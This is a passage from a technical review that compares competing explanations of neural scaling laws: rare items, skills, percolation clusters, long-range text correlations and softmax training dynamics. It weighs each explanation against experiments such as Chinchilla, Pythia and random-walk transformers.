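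Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book. The learning curve followed a power law reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster than the power law because the text has a finite number of different words. The frequency of a word is roughly proportional to 1/rank, so a is close to 0 and the formula gives an exponent close to 0. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28 would require a to be about 0.39. If rare items explain the scaling of language models, the items must be something other than single words.

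### Skills in place of facts

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues describe learning as acquiring skills, which they call quanta. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that some skills reduce the loss more than others, and that how often skills are useful follows a power law. If a network needs a certain number of relevant examples to learn a skill, Hutter's calculation gives the same data exponent, a/(1 + a).

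Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task whose input is a string of bits. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law. The loss on a single subtask dropped suddenly once the network had enough data, parameters or training steps, while the average over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies a simplified version of this task that permits exact calculation.

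This experiment shows that the mechanism works when the data have the required structure, but not that text has that structure. Testing that would require listing the skills in text and measuring their frequencies without using the loss curve, just as testing the distance account requires a separate measurement of d.

The quanta model also weakens the evidence that the previous section drew from the rough agreement with Chinchilla. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, the skills it lacks have a total frequency of order N^(-a). The model-size exponent is then a and the data exponent is a/(1 + a). Havrilla and Liao's manifold theory relates the two exponents by the same formula, so the agreement supports both theories equally.

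### Clusters from percolation

Hutter and Michaud assume a power law among items or skills. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Ari Brill tries to derive one and to include the manifold account in the same model. Brill represents the possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and connects two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer at both. Since the way people encode inputs has little to do with the task, Brill treats the connections as random, each present with probability p. Connected points form clusters, and a learner can generalise within a cluster but not between clusters.

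In percolation theory, the mathematics of such random connections, the clusters change abruptly at a critical value of p. Well above it, one huge cluster dominates the data, and the task is to learn a function on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. At the critical value, there are clusters of all sizes. If the grid has at least six dimensions, the probability that a random point belongs to a cluster of size s or more falls as s^(-1/2). Brill takes the rank k of a cluster to be proportional to this probability, so the size of the kth-largest cluster is proportional to k^(-2). This is the case a = 1 in Hutter's formula, which gives a data exponent of 1/2.

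The ranking step is debatable because it gives large clusters extra weight, as if one found clusters by picking random points. If each cluster counts once, the number of clusters of size s or more falls as s^(-3/2), so the size of the kth largest cluster falls only as k^(-2/3). Hutter's formula then does not apply, because it requires sizes that fall faster than 1/k.

The distance between examples still matters inside each cluster. In a grid with at least six dimensions, clusters at the critical value are fractals with an intrinsic dimension D of 4. If a cluster contains a share q of the data, it receives about n q training points, and the error on it falls as (n q)^(-c/D). Here c is 2 for copying the nearest label and 4 for a piecewise-linear fit. Adding up the clusters gives

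loss ≈ A n^(-a/(1+a)) + B n^(-c/D),

where A and B are constants. The term with the smaller exponent dominates for large n. With a = 1 and c = 4, the distance term falls as 1/n and the sizes of the clusters set the exponent at 1/2. Distance would take over only if the clusters had more than eight dimensions. With c = 2 the two exponents are equal, and the loss gains a logarithmic factor.

Brill's prediction for language models is therefore 0.5, while the fits to Chinchilla gave 0.28 and 0.37. Brill infers that models could still make better use of their data, but the gap could also mean that text lacks this structure. The theory does not require p to be near its critical value, but Brill argues that people choose data sets that a model can learn from, which rules out values far from it. The data look random when p is far below the critical value, and learning is very slow when p is far above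 it.

To test the formula, Brill simulated data sets of 316 clusters of 300 to 30 million points each, and trained a form of nearest-neighbour regression on them. Across 50 random repetitions, the loss closely followed the prediction. However, the learner was given each point's cluster, and Brill fitted a separate scale factor for every cluster. The simulation also grew each cluster from a random starting point, which builds in the debatable ranking. The experiment therefore confirms how the errors of separate clusters add up, but it doesn't show that networks discover clusters or that real data contain them.

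Later experiments under Brill's mentorship placed a single cluster in ordinary space. Copying the nearest example's label gave an exponent of 0.49, close to the 2/4 that the distance account predicts, regardless of the number of coordinates. Neural networks were expected to reach 4/4, but the first attempts gave exponents of only about 0.5 and 0.7, even after extensive tuning. With a more variable target function, the expected exponent appeared between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, but not above 10,000.

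### Correlations across longer stretches of text

Words in a text depend on earlier words, and the dependence weakens as the words get further apart. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model needs more data to detect weaker dependence, and that this sets the data exponent.

The first is how strongly tokens t places apart are correlated. For every pair of tokens, one compares how often they occur t places apart with how often they would by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix measures the strongest correlation at separation t, and Cagnetta and colleagues find that it falls roughly as t^(-β). With n training tokens, random sampling produces spurious correlations of order n^(-1/2). A real correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this, so the greatest usable separation t* satisfies

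(t*)^(-β) = n^(-1/2), which gives t* = n^(1/(2β)).

The second property is how much a longer context helps. Let H_t be the uncertainty about the next token for someone who knows the previous t tokens and uses them perfectly. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that H_t approaches its final value H_∞ as t^(-γ). If a model makes nearly perfect use of the last t* tokens and no use of earlier ones, its loss is about H at t*, and

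loss − H_∞ ∝ (t*)^(-γ) = n^(-γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | Data needed to double the usable context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 3.4 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 3.7 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on increasing amounts of each text. They estimated the learning curve's slope from its first few points and then from more. On WikiText the 95% interval for the slope overlapped with the predicted range for all 8 points, and on TinyStories for up to 10 of the first 12.

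They also plotted separate learning curves for predictions from the last 1 token, 2 tokens and so on. After dividing n by t^(2β) and multiplying the loss by t^γ, the curves nearly coincided. This is stronger evidence than a matching slope, because it tests how the data requirement changes with context length. But for one LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, outside the measured range.

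On the distance account, learning to use a longer context should be much slower, because a longer context can vary in more directions. Cagnetta and colleagues assume instead that once a correlation is detectable, a deep network quickly learns to use it. They checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the loss approached its floor faster than n^(-γ/(2β)).

The formula has no adjustable constants, but one of its inputs, γ, was estimated partly with neural networks. Counting can't determine H_t for long contexts because almost every long context is unique, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Models of several different designs, including one that isn't a neural network, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

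Another problem is that they fitted γ to the total loss, without subtracting the irreducible loss H_∞, and compared the result with the slope of the total loss. If H_∞ is substantial, both numbers are too low by a similar factor. The formula can then match the slope over the measured range and still give the wrong exponent for larger data sets.

The range of context lengths is also small. Even with the most data, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, while the largest current models can take in more than 100,000. On WikiText, the rate at which correlations decay changes after about 32 tokens, and the value of β in the table describes only the decay before that point. If β changes at greater separations, the data exponent should change too.

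### Training steps and the softmax function

Most large language models see each piece of text about once, so training on ten times the data takes about ten times as many steps. A loss curve alone can't show whether the extra data or the extra steps caused an improvement. Liu and Gore argue that the steps are the main cause. Their exponent of 1/3 comes from a calculation in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

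A language model computes a score y_i for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^(y_i) by the sum of all the exponentials. A token gets a probability close to 1 only if its score is much larger than the others. Suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase the overall scale b of its scores.

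The cross-entropy loss is then small except where the two highest scores nearly tie. After multiplication by b, a tie remains close only if the original gap was below about 1/b. If small gaps are neither especially rare nor especially common, the share of such cases is proportional to 1/b, so

loss ≈ C/b, with slope −C/b².

Training by gradient descent changes b at a rate proportional to the steepness of the loss. With τ for training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and with constant factors absorbed into C,

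db/dτ = C/b², so b³ = 3Cτ.

The scale b therefore grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(-1/3). Larger scores reduce the loss, but they also weaken the gradient that increases them. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as many steps at a constant learning rate. If every step uses the same amount of new text, n is proportional to τ and the data exponent is 1/3.

This argument requires only that the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, and it holds until b approaches the value that matches those probabilities. It doesn't involve the dimension of the data or the frequency of rare items. In simulations with a single layer and 128 possible outputs, Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell almost exponentially when the correct probabilities were nearly equal, and as a power law when they were concentrated. They also found an exponent of 1/3 with power-law data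 and with handwritten digits.

They then evaluated saved copies of the Pythia language models from different points in training. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided, and the fitted exponents were close to 1/3. In Liu and Gore's later fits to four of these models, the exponents ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. The OLMo models behaved similarly.

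The details of the Pythia runs fit the derivation less well. The spread of the scores first grew roughly as τ^(1/3), as predicted, but then stopped growing while the loss continued to fall at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights, and say that their solvable model cannot explain why these changes also give an exponent of 1/3. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions inside a model, which set how much attention each earlier token receives. Each softmax can contribute its own τ^(-1/3) term.

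Liu and Gore conclude that language models are limited by the number of training steps, not by the amount of unique text. Once the text is large and varied enough, they expect further steps to reduce the loss even if the text repeats. They think changes to the data or the network's design affect the power law's constant factor but not its exponent. Their fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer cannot test the claim about repetition, because steps and unique text grew together in those training runs.

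To explain the smaller exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues, Liu and Gore suggest that the theory based on language statistics may describe early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the softmax effect takes over later. This is plausible, but Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss, and leaving it in would lower their slopes even without a change of regime.

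*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites studies in which the design of a network or its training method changed the exponent. In one, building the symmetries of physics into networks that predict forces between atoms changed their data exponent. That task does not involve choosing among tokens, so it is weak evidence about language models. A more relevant study used artificial hierarchical languages and found that convolutional networks improved faster with data than transformers, the usual design for language models. Wang also lists studies that support stable exponents, including one that found similar data exponents under several changes to the training set-up.

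### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict the next node in random walks on a graph. The graph had about 8,000 nodes connected at random by about 50,000 links, and each step of a walk moved to a random neighbour. All nodes have similar numbers of links, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so the data have no power-law frequencies or correlations.

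The loss above the irreducible level still followed a power law in n, with an exponent of 0.75. An exponential curve fitted much worse, with about 24 times the squared error. Hutter's mechanism requires a wide range of frequencies, and the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues requires useful links at ever greater separations. Neither exists here, because the current node already contains everything that helps predict the next one.

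The distance account does not explain the result either. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that sequences of separate symbols have "no obvious data manifold". The graph also has only 8,000 nodes, so a large training set contains every node many times. A learner that looked only at the current node would always find an exact match, and its remaining error would come from the randomness of the next step.

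Such a learner could count how often each node follows each other node. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the excess loss of this method falls as 1/n. The data therefore contain enough information for an exponent of 1, so the transformers' smaller exponent of 0.75 must come from the network or its training. This supports Liu and Gore's general view, but 0.75 is far from 1/3.

They also trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. In the simplest version, each token depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real web pages. Small language models generated the intermediate versions.

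| Training sequences | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,000 nodes | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Text from pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The data exponent varied less across the four kinds of text than the model-size exponent did. The second row is a problem for any theory that relies only on long-range correlations, because a longer context gives no benefit on text made from neighbouring pairs. That text still has rare items, since the pair frequencies roughly follow a power law.

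The data exponent also varied with the training set-up. In another experiment on the same kind of web text, with longer sequences, larger batches and a different way of scaling the network's weights, it was 0.51 instead of 0.41. This counts against an exponent that depends only on the text, and against a universal exponent of 1/3. However, Barkeshli and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each run, so n was not exactly proportional to the training time τ on which Liu and colleagues base their prediction.

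Barkeshli and colleagues' analysis of Chinchilla raises a similar doubt. When they fitted each model size separately, instead of using one formula for all sizes, most data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average was 0.41 after they removed two outliers. Liu and Gore's good fit with a fixed 1/3 therefore doesn't rule out other values. But the separate fits have many more adjustable constants, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their results depend on which range of n they include.

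### What each account predicts

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when an experiment changes one property and holds the others fixed. In the table, "no change" means that the exponent stays the same, though the constant in front may still change.

| Account | Higher intrinsic dimension | Larger share of rare items | Correlations that fade faster with separation | More passes over the same data |
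|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, 2/d or 4/d | Smaller exponent | No change for bounded data | No change unless d changes | Help until the network fits the data |
| Rare items or skills, a/(1 + a) | No change | Smaller exponent | No change | Help with items already seen, but reveal no new ones |
| Percolation, near the critical point | Smaller exponent only if c/D is below a/(1 + a) | Smaller exponent if cluster sizes set the rate | No change unless the clusters change | Help within known clusters, but reveal no new ones |
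| Language statistics, γ/(2β) | No change | No change unless γ or β changes | Smaller exponent if γ stays the same | Do not make weaker correlations detectable |
| Softmax training, 1/3 | No change | No change | No change | Continue to lower the loss if the data are varied enough |

More than one mechanism can operate at once. If their errors add, the error that falls most slowly dominates for large n, as in Brill's formula. So a data set could follow the distance account at one size and the rare-items account at another.

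The best evidence for the first column is still the teacher-student experiment of Bahri and colleagues, where the exponent followed 4/d. Every student trained for the same number of steps, so extra steps cannot explain why the loss fell as n grew. The data had no rare items or word order, and the result does not show which mechanism dominates in text.

Comparing TinyStories with WikiText doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of correlations, because their values of β are the same within the margin of error and most of the difference between the predicted exponents comes from γ. A better test would use artificial languages in which the experimenter can vary β while keeping γ fixed.

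Training on repeated data can distinguish the softmax account from the others. Suppose a model trains on the same varied text for ten times as long at the same learning rate. If the softmax account is right, the part of the loss due to incomplete training falls by 54%. Under the other accounts, the loss stops improving once the model has learned what the n examples can teach it. In the bit-string experiment of Michaud and colleagues, networks trained with cross-entropy made many passes over their data, and the loss still followed a power law in the number of distinct examples. At least in that experiment, a shortage of data limited the networks even when they could take more steps.
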